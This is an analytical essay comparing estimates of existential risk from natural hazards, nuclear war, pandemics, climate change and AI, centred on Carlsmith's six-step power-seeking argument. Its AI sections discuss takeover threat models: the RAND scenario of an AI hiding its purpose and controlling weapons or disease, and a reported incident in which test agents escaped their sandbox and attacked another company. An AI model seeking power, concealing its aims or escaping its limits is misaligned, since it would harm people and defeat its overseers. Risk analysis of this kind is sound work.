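The ratings are informal, and every method got at least one poor rating. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Beard and colleagues also complained that researchers keep repeating poor estimates when better ones exist. For example, a 1990 estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is popular among people who study existential risk, but volcanologists often see it as pessimistic, and most other estimates are lower.

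In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute noted from the ratings that the methods that give better results are harder to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020) but thought the field could easily improve on both counts, for instance by writing down its assumptions, which takes little effort. Baum also doubted that every decision needs a number, because an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

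In his reply, he also splits the probability of extinction from a hazard into *P*₁ × *P*₂, where *P*₁ is the chance that the event happens and *P*₂ is the chance that it then kills everyone. Records of past events mostly help to estimate *P*₁, so estimates of *P*₂ depend largely on judgement.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

For natural hazards, the length of time humans have survived limits the whole product, without separate estimates of each factor. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from fossil evidence that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes have a constant chance *μ* of ending the species each year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a rate of one in 1,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−200), which is practically zero,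 so the true rate must be much lower.

To find the highest believable rate, they had to decide how lucky humanity might have been. Suppose that surviving this long was a one-in-ten chance. Then e^(−200,000*μ*) = 0.1, so *μ* is 2.303 / 200,000, or about one in 87,000 a year. If it was a one-in-a-million chance, *μ* is 13.8 / 200,000, or about one in 14,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. Longer records give lower ceilings:

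| Starting point | Years | Ceiling if survival was a one-in-a-million chance | Ceiling if it was a one-in-ten chance | The one-in-ten ceiling per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.11% |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 0.04% |
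| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

These are ceilings, and the record would look the same if the true rate were a thousand times lower. The one-in-ten standard doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the rate is below the ceiling, because that claim would require a view of which rates were plausible before looking at the record. The last row is the most debatable, because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, and a disaster that killed one human species but spared another would count there as survival.

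The tournament's estimate of 0.004% for natural extinction by 2100 is below every ceiling in the table. Ord's estimates for natural pandemics and supervolcanoes add up to 0.02% per century, about twice the lowest ceiling, though they also include collapses that leave survivors.

The ceilings fit what is known about other species and particular hazards. The median human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. An asteroid at least five kilometres across hits the Earth about once in six million years, and the vast lava flows linked to some mass extinctions happen once every 20 to 30 million years. Smaller supervolcanic eruptions fit the ceilings less easily, because one recent estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years. At that rate people have lived through about a dozen, so very few can be deadly enough to end the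 species. The largest eruption of the past two million years was 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

Astronomers have found about 95% of asteroids at least a kilometre across and worked out their paths, so researchers no longer have to rely on the long-run frequency of impacts. Ord puts the chance of an impact in the coming century at one in 120,000, which is 24 times lower than the long-run figure of one in 5,000.

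### Can survivors learn anything from surviving?

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that cause extinction happen, because nobody can look back on their own extinction. If evolution and culture take 200,000 years to produce someone who can date fossils, everyone who dates fossils will find that their ancestors survived for at least 200,000 years, however dangerous the world is.

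Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection by modelling how a species becomes able to study its own past. In their simplest model, this ability arises by chance at a constant rate. If it typically takes a million years to arise, but natural disasters typically end a species within a thousand, almost every species dies out first. The few that gain the ability do so unusually early, and on average they look back on only about 1,000 years. Humans look back on a far longer past, which is evidence against a high extinction rate even after allowing for the fact that only surviving species can look back. In this model, the correction can raise the upper bound of one in 87,000 to about one in 53,000 at most, and the upper bound of one in 14,000 to one in 12,000.

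This answer fails if science can't arise early. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years to arise, humanity's survival for that long is no evidence about the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed timetable is implausible. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is less than one in 200 million. Anyone who believes humanity was that lucky would need a strong reason to think that an early start to science was even less likely. They also point to archaeological evidence of art and advanced tools in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Making tools takes far less knowledge than dating fossils, but the evidence suggests that development could have been much faster or slower than it was.

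Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and denies that the record is biased at all. A simple case shows why. Suppose that *λ* potentially fatal events are expected over the period, and each has a chance *p* of killing everyone. Survivors will on average have seen only *λ*(1 − *p*) of them, so their record does look too safe. But survival is itself evidence of a low rate, because its probability is e^(−*λp*). The chance of surviving and seeing *n* events is

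e^(−*λp*) × e^(−*λ*(1−*p*)) × [*λ*(1 − *p*)]ⁿ / *n*!

The two exponentials combine, making the expression proportional to e^(−*λ*)*λ*ⁿ, which is the ordinary formula for estimating a rate from *n* events, with no correction for survivorship. On this argument, as Thomas puts it, the two effects cancel out.

The dispute is then about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence, given that they could not have observed anything else. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues don't need to settle this, because their models already assume that observers exist. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the problem in another way for cosmic disasters, using the ages of planets and stars and the Earth's rather late formation in the history of the universe. If something regularly destroyed large regions of space, most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier.

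A more serious limit is that the survival argument covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. A small asteroid impact could now start a nuclear war if a government mistook it for an attack, and air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally. The ceilings still help a little, because any estimate above them implies that modern conditions have raised the risk. Putting the risk of extinction from natural disease at one in 1,000 a year implies an increase of at least 14-fold, or at least 870-fold on the strictest ceiling.

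The argument also covers only the survival of the species, not of civilisation, which is far younger. The one-in-ten standard allows a chance of collapse of up to 4.5% per century when applied to 5,000 years of cities instead of 200,000 years of people.

### Nuclear war: eighty-one years without one

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 reveals little about how likely one is. By the same formula, 81 years without a nuclear war exclude only rates above 2.8% a year at the one-in-ten standard. At a rate of 2.8%, a nuclear war within the next century would be 94% likely.

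Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with no precedent, gives a best guess rather than a ceiling. If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next year at 1 / (*n* + 2), which here is 1/83, or 1.2%. But the rule gives 1962 and 1995 equal weight, and it leaves out what historians know about how close the superpowers came to war.

Near misses can also be used to estimate the probability of nuclear war. The Lancet Commission counted 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or about one every three years. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/23 chance of ending in war, which works out at 1.4% a year. This is almost the same as the earlier figure because both calculations mostly reflect the fact that there has been no nuclear war. To learn more from the near misses, a researcher has to judge how near each one was, and the same false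 alarm can be evidence that the system is fragile or that its safeguards work.

Martin Hellman, an engineer, tried to do this by multiplying the probabilities of four successive steps toward war. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a dangerous incident occurs in one year out of ten. A third of incidents grow into a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, a tenth of such crises lead someone to use a nuclear weapon, and a third of those cases become an all-out war. The probability of all-out war is then 0.11% a year. If the last three guesses are each half the true value, the probability is actually 0.89%. Beard and colleagues note that Hellman openly selected his evidence to avoid looking alarmist.

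A fault tree makes such guesses more systematic but still depends on them. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, quote one analysis of accidental war between the United States and Russia that gave a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year. Over a century, this runs from one chance in 1,000 to near certainty, and neither the ends of the range nor its midpoint is a forecast. Rowe and Beard expect many officials to dismiss such a wide range as a sign of ignorance, but they think the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention.

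In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed nuclear experts about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Such a forecast covers the outbreak of a war and its immediate toll. To estimate the risk of extinction, a forecaster must also predict what happens to the survivors.

A nuclear war would lead to existential catastrophe through nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities would have to reach the upper atmosphere and stay there for years, harvests would have to fail, and the survivors would have to be unable to feed themselves. Climate modellers disagree about how much soot would form and spread, and how strongly it would affect the climate. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill over two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and over five billion after a war between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues had modelled a nuclear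 exchange in 2019 and found that less soot formed and spread, with milder effects on the climate.

Even the higher toll would leave around three billion people alive, so the models can't supply a probability of extinction, and estimates of it depend on what the estimators believe about those survivors. The world's arsenals have also shrunk, from more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023. Much of the record of near misses therefore comes from a time when a war could have been considerably worse.

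Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combine the chance of nuclear war with the chance that it would cause extinction. They take Kennedy's odds for 1962, at least one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in extinction. The risk that year would then be at least one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit for all natural causes. But 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year. With Laplace's 1.2% in place of Kennedy's odds, the risk falls to one in 83,000 a year, or roughly 0.1% per century. This happens to match Ord's figure, but the one in 1,000 is only an assumption. Using one in 100 would raise the result tenfold, and using one in 100,000 would lower it a hundredfold.

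### Pandemics and the shape of the tail

There have been enough epidemics to show that small outbreaks are common and very large ones are rare. Researchers often describe this pattern with a power law, in which the share of events that kill at least *x* people is (*m* / *x*)ᵃ, where *m* is the smallest death toll in the data. The exponent *a* determines how quickly events become rarer as the death toll rises.

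Samotsvety's forecasters counted four pandemics in the past hundred years that killed over a million people in a single year. Extending a power law from that point to the death of all eight billion people gives very different answers for different exponents:

| Exponent *a* | Share of million-death pandemics that would kill everyone | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 89 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.05% |
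| 1.5 | 1 in 716,000 | 0.0006% |

Four events are too few to determine the exponent, and changing it by even 0.1 alters the result 2.5-fold. The choice of curve matters even more. One actuarial study assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability falls much faster as the death toll rises. If the average toll were 20 million, the chance that a given pandemic killed eight billion people would be less than 1 in 10^170.

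For natural disease, an exponent of 0.5 implies a 4.4% risk of extinction per century, 40 times the 0.11% ceiling from the survival record. Either the exponent is wrong or the power law breaks down before deaths reach the whole population. The law probably does break down. With an exponent of 1, it implies that 99% of the pandemics that kill at least 99% of humanity would kill everyone, even though the last survivors would be the most isolated or resistant people. By one estimate, epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas, but many people survived.

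Estimates for engineered disease have no such check. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) fitted a power law to deaths from biological warfare and terrorism, for which there is much less data. They considered extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but could not rule it out. Ord's estimate of one in 30 covers a broader outcome than extinction and is not based on a fitted curve.

Other researchers have estimated the risk of a laboratory accident starting a pandemic by multiplying how often a worker becomes infected with a modified influenza virus by how often the infection then escapes containment. Beard and colleagues report that two sets of authors used the same model and reached answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. One of these authors, the virologist Ron Fouchier, argued that past accident rates overstate the danger because laboratories have become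 safer. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, has warned that the historical record may understate the risk from disease in general, because travel, crowded cities and factory farming may have increased it.

Manheim also asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that would kill a billion people. At first many denied that it could happen. He then pressed them to explain why, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Most came to a rough agreement, and only one still called it impossible, on the grounds that public health services would always stop it in time. None wanted to be quoted, because they feared for their reputations. So a figure from a survey of specialists may be low partly because the interviewer didn't press them to justify their answers.

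In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how help from AI would change the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic. The risk of extinction would not necessarily rise in the same proportion. If AI mostly helped amateurs make known pathogens, small attacks could become five times as common while the risk of extinction hardly changed. That risk would rise much more if AI helped experts design new ones.

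### Climate change: a low figure for a poorly studied extreme

Estimates for climate change start from physical models, which Beard and colleagues rate highly. But few of these models were built to study catastrophe, so extreme results appear as outliers, and scientists disagree about whether to treat them as warnings or as model errors.

The uncertainty begins with climate sensitivity. Rowe and Beard cite an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that a value above 6°C was "very unlikely", which the panel defines as a probability of 0–10%. Scientists have since narrowed the range, but the probability of extreme values still depends on the shape of the distribution they assume. For example, a normal and a lognormal distribution can both have a median of 3°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C. The chance of exceeding 8°C is then 0.002% under the normal distribution and 0.08%,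 or 40 times as high, under the lognormal, which has a longer upper tail.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention an older, rough estimate of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, which would make most of the planet too hot for people. That now looks too high, because such warming would require, for example, carbon dioxide to quadruple and each doubling to add 10°C, twice the upper limit that scientists hold with 95% confidence. The usual models may still leave out some effects. Schneider and colleagues found in 2019 that at about 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly three times today's level, certain low clouds might break up and add another 8°C, though they stressed how uncertain this was.

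Estimates of the chance that climate change directly causes human extinction are low mainly because estimators can't identify a way it would happen. Warming takes decades, and large cooler regions would remain habitable at the temperatures scientists consider likely. Kemp and colleagues replied in 2022 that researchers have dangerously neglected the worst cases, including the possibility that warming makes other threats worse. This is a good argument for more research and wider error margins, but a weaker one for any particular higher figure, because we don't know what the missing studies would find.

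Tables that assign each catastrophe to its final cause, as Ord's does, also hide the indirect effects of warming. If nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and climate change accounts for a fifth of that risk, climate change's share is 0.02%. That would be 20 times Halstead's best guess for the entire indirect risk from climate change.

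## How figures for AI are built, and why they come out higher

There is no record of AI taking over from humans, so estimates of the risk come from arguments, or from polls of people who have probably heard those arguments. Ord reached his 10% by multiplying two guesses. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the question into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

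### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that advanced AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

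The last two columns of this table show how the final result changes if only the step in that row moves by ten percentage points (the last row stops at 100%).

| Step | Probability | Running product | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
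| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% |

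The two steps at 40% affect the result most. On the third step, Carlsmith worried that developers select systems for good behaviour in tests without directly controlling or understanding their goals. But he thought that training against visible misbehaviour might help a lot, and that fifty years is a long time to make progress. On the fifth, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of ending human control. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and by one estimate he cites, COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. He expected companies and governments to respond to such a disaster, though perhaps not well enough.

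Changing the probability of one step by ten points makes little difference to the result, but changing several in the same direction makes a large one. Raising each of the first five by ten points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. People are likely to disagree with Carlsmith in the same direction at several steps, because someone who trusts governments and companies to behave sensibly will probably lower the third, fourth and fifth together.

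In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change gives no new figures for the steps, but adding eight percentage points to each of the first five would produce an estimate that high. Earlier, he had tried low and high values for every step and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Six steps of 46% each give 1%, and six of 86% give 40%, so neither result requires an extreme estimate for any one step. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

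### Whether a long chain misleads

A common objection is that such chains make almost anything look unlikely. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so each extra step lowers the result. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%. People may also fail to fully assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, they would evidently be hard to control, so the chance of worse damage should be higher than it seems today.

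A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. Carlsmith gives the example of someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He considered adding a percentage point or two for such cases. Even with that addition, the estimate would leave out people misusing AI that does what they want, and harmful systems that don't seek power.

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers wanted a larger correction. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli objected that Carlsmith had described what must go wrong for a catastrophe rather than what must go right for humanity to reach lasting safety. When safety depends on several steps, the risk can be large even if each step is likely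 to succeed. Suppose researchers must find a reliable method, every leading developer must use it, and governments must keep it in use. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before, humanity has about a 51% chance of reaching safety and a 49% risk of failing.

Carlsmith did rewrite his argument in positive terms, as a list of ways for things to go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. But he negated the same six steps, so this tests whether the wording affected his estimate and doesn't address Eli's objection. They disagree about whether many things have to happen for a catastrophe to occur or for us to avoid one. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration were also divided on this question.

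In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied to the worry about long chains of steps that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how much it requires. Someone who simply answers "20%" may not have noticed that people have to build the system, use it and then fail to contain it. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

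The opposite objection is that multiplying six guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. Carlsmith accepted much of this and asked readers to treat his figures as very tentative. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, chose his own probabilities for the six steps without looking at Carlsmith's. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he got 3%, then decided he had set the fourth step too low and moved to about 4%. The close match with Carlsmith is weak evidence about the true risk, since both men used the same steps and Shah thought the difference tiny beside the overall uncertainty. The exercise did show that Shah was more optimistic about remedies. Finding such disagreements seems to be the best use for the chain, which is much less useful for settling them.

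### What surveys of AI researchers add

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

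The survey also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The typical answer was 5%, with or without a 100-year limit in the question. Either respondents expected any such disaster to happen within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls the 5% a mean. It is almost certainly the median, because at least two in five respondents gave 10% or more, and the highest answers would pull a mean well above 5%.

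The question's wording affected answers more than its deadline did. Across versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. The median for the version with the highest share must have been at least 10%, compared with a typical answer of 5%. On a separate question about how good or bad the effects of advanced AI would be, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

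The effect was much larger for dates. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. On the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away for respondents asked to name a year for a given probability, and 34 years away for those asked to name a probability for a given year. An estimate of extinction by a certain date depends on when powerful AI arrives, so this instability affects it too.

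AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent severe loss of power. The median was 10% and the mean 18%. Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in what is evidently the same survey, a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

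The median may have doubled since 2023 without much change of opinion. Respondents favour round numbers, so the median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. On the 2023 version of the question with the fewest high answers, the median would have doubled if about nine in every hundred respondents had raised their answer to 10%. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the 2024 survey replied, and nobody knows whether the rest are less worried.

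Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in one of the surveys and regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers consider the risk a concern. In a study described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers wrote about AI in their own words, and only 3% were most worried about existential risk. This is compatible with the survey results, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about harms already happening. But the study suggests that few researchers think about extinction unprompted.

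Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill at forecasting. Most of them have presumably not worked through anything like Carlsmith's six steps, so their 10% is better evidence of how widespread the worry is than of how large the risk is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among researchers. The paper attributes this partly to training data that includes published polls, so treating the models as additional experts would count the polls twice.

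### RAND on whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND studied in physical detail whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to the whole species, then tried to refute it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate.

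They concluded that even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. They considered disease a plausible threat. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach them in some other way. Ordinary global warming would leave some regions habitable, but a deliberate and concealed release of much stronger greenhouse gases might not.

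In all of these scenarios the AI would need to aim for human extinction and control the relevant physical systems. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after the society that maintained it had collapsed. Vermeer thought this immensely difficult but not impossible, and ruled out the possibility of it happening by accident. He doubted that the usual forecasts of between zero and 10% were much use to policymakers, and he gives no probability in his article.

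It would be a mistake to treat his four requirements as another chain of independent guesses to multiply, because a system that could run power stations and factories without people would probably also be good at persuading people. The study also covers only dangers that people already understand, so it can't rule out a method nobody has thought of.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a different objection, that AI systems in firm control of the world could take as long as they liked to remove the remaining people. This makes the last survivors much less of an obstacle, but it assumes that AI has already won control, which is Carlsmith's fifth step and the step that would need defending. The last deaths might also come centuries after 2100, outside the tournament's forecast, while Ord would count the catastrophe from the moment people lost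 control.

### Why estimators put AI above war and disease

Many people who rank AI first do so because an AI system could act as an adversary. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system in conflict with people could change its plans when they responded and search for anyone a first attack missed.

But people adapt too, and they would start out controlling the armies, factories and power supply. Carlsmith lists many obstacles for such a system. Computer chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars, research often needs laboratories and slow physical experiments, and large projects are hard to hide. Defenders might also have AI systems that work as intended. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according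 to some researchers* that turning a biological design into something that works is likely to fail at many points. An adversary's ability to adapt is a good reason to expect few survivors if AI gets far ahead, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to get ahead in the first place.

AI also seems to lack a natural limit on the harm it can do. Arsenals run out, and an epidemic slows when fewer people are left to infect, but an AI system that gained from removing everyone would have a reason to continue. The best counterargument, from RAND's work, is that if AI has to kill with weapons, disease or warming, it faces the limits of those methods, and a warhead does the same damage whoever launches it. This argument is weaker because a system that was better than people at research might find other methods, and nobody can estimate how likely that is by examining the known ones.

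The expectation that powerful AI will arrive this century explains why AI belongs in a forecast for the century, but is only a weak reason to rank it first. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so an estimate for nuclear war needs no discount for the chance that nobody builds them. Carlsmith's estimate for AI includes such a discount, the 65% he gives the first step, but replacing it with 100% would raise his result only from 5.1% to 7.9%. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration mostly expected powerful AI by 2100 and still thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely.

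Finally, AI can cause an existential catastrophe without mass death. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require anyone to die, because its fifth step is a permanent loss of human power. His sixth step puts the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe at 95%, which leaves a little room for the AI systems in charge to create a good future anyway. Critics can reply that the argument depends heavily on the loss being permanent. Estimators usually expect the survivors of a nuclear war to rebuild over the centuries, and they could be just as optimistic about people who had lost control to AI. The cases differ, though, because nothing would be actively preventing the survivors of a war from rebuilding. War can also end in a lasting tyranny, so a fair comparison would count that outcome under war too. Catastrophe without mass death can't fully explain why the estimates for AI are higher, because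 the tournament counted only deaths and the superforecasters still ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction.

### How far the two kinds of estimate differ

Researchers can use the frequency of past wars and outbreaks to estimate how likely another one is. This makes estimates for war and disease look more solid than those for AI, which rest on argument. But researchers still have to judge how likely a war or an outbreak is to kill everyone, as they do for AI.

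The nuclear estimate of roughly 0.1% per century uses the historical record only for the chance of a war, which is about 70% over a century at Laplace's rate. It then divides this by 1,000, based on one unsupported guess about the survivors. By comparison, Carlsmith's six guesses together lower the probability by a factor of about 20.

AI comes out higher because its estimators thought survivors, or people resisting, were much less likely to recover, not because they had less data. If Carlsmith had given his fifth step a chance of one in 1,000, his result would have been 0.013%, about an eighth of Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war. Carlsmith's result falls below Ord's once that step drops under about 0.8%, although Ord's figure covers a longer period. Anyone ranking the two risks should spend most of their effort on this step and the corresponding step for war.

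AI is beginning to have its own record of incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test worked and outwit it. This is some evidence about Carlsmith's fourth step, since the systems acted outside the limits their developers had set. But the damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and the agents' apparent aim was narrow. As with nuclear false alarms, an estimator would have to judge how close each incident came to something worse.

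### What thin evidence should do to a figure

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped to found modern AI, said of the risk, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times, 2026). People who agree with him can still disagree about what number to use.

Some think a claim with so little evidence deserves a figure near zero. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that it has to be possible to prove or disprove scientific claims. Carlsmith had a related doubt about his own argument, which described "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities,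 but admitted he did so only hazily.

These are good reasons to lower a figure, but not to zero. Someone who gives Carlsmith's original argument a weight of only one in ten, and thinks AI otherwise poses no risk, still gets 0.5%, five times Ord's figure for nuclear war. To get down to 0.1%, they would have to be 98% sure that the argument is worthless. Khlaaf's standard also counts against confident claims that the risk is tiny, since nobody can test a figure of one in a million either. And a detailed story is less likely than the general outcome it illustrates, so showing that one scenario is far-fetched removes only that scenario's share of the risk.

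Another option is to start from a reference class, a group of similar cases with known outcomes. This method can support almost any figure unless there is a reason to prefer one class over the rest. If AI belongs with 20 earlier technologies that transformed society, none of which ended humanity, Laplace's rule gives it a 1/22 chance of doing so, or 4.5%. If it belongs with 1,000 earlier inventions, the chance is 0.1%. Past predictions of the end of the world would suggest a low risk, since all of them have failed. Ord's comparison with other animals suggests a higher one, but Carlsmith found it suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

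The remaining view, that ignorance should only widen the range, is the easiest to defend, but people often miss that widening the range can raise the mean. Suppose an estimator thinks that 0.5%, 1% and 2% are equally plausible values for the risk. The mean is 1.2%. If the estimator becomes less sure and replaces them with 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the middle value is the same but the mean rises to 3.7%. Anyone who uses the mean to make decisions will then treat the risk as about three times as large merely because they know less about it. Someone who finds that absurd has to argue that the high values deserve less weight than the low ones, which takes evidence about AI.

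The estimate for war should be treated the same way. The guess that one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in extinction is as poorly supported as most of Carlsmith's steps. If one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100 are equally plausible, the mean is 3.7 times the middle value, and a risk of 0.1% per century becomes 0.37%. With Carlsmith's original 5% unchanged, the risk from AI falls from about 50 times the risk from war to about 14 times. But his low, central and high results of 1%, 5% and 40% have a mean of about 15%, which is roughly 40 times the revised risk from war.

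## Putting mismatched definitions and time spans on one scale

Carlsmith's 5% covers the years to 2070, while the 0.1% for nuclear war covers a century. If the risk stays the same from year to year, simple arithmetic can correct for a difference in time span. Differences in definition are harder to correct because estimators rarely say how much of a figure comes from extinction rather than other outcomes.

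### Converting to a century

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over *T* years is *P*, and the annual hazard (the chance that it happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before) never changes. The chance of getting through one year is then (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). Getting through a century takes 100 such years in a row, so the chance of a catastrophe within a century is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(100/*T*)

Leslie's risk of at least 30% over five centuries becomes 1 − 0.7^(0.2), or 6.9% per century. Aird made this conversion for several early estimates, and the same formula works for the tournament's totals:

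| Estimate | Published figure | Years | Annual hazard | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, extinction | 30% | 500 | 0.07% | 6.9% |
| Oxford survey of 2008, extinction | 19% | 92 | 0.23% | 20.5% |
| Rees, end of present civilisation | 50% | 97 | 0.71% | 51.1% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 16.7% | 100 | 0.18% | 16.7% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction | 1% | 78 | 0.013% | 1.3% |
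| Tournament experts, extinction | 6% | 78 | 0.079% | 7.6% |

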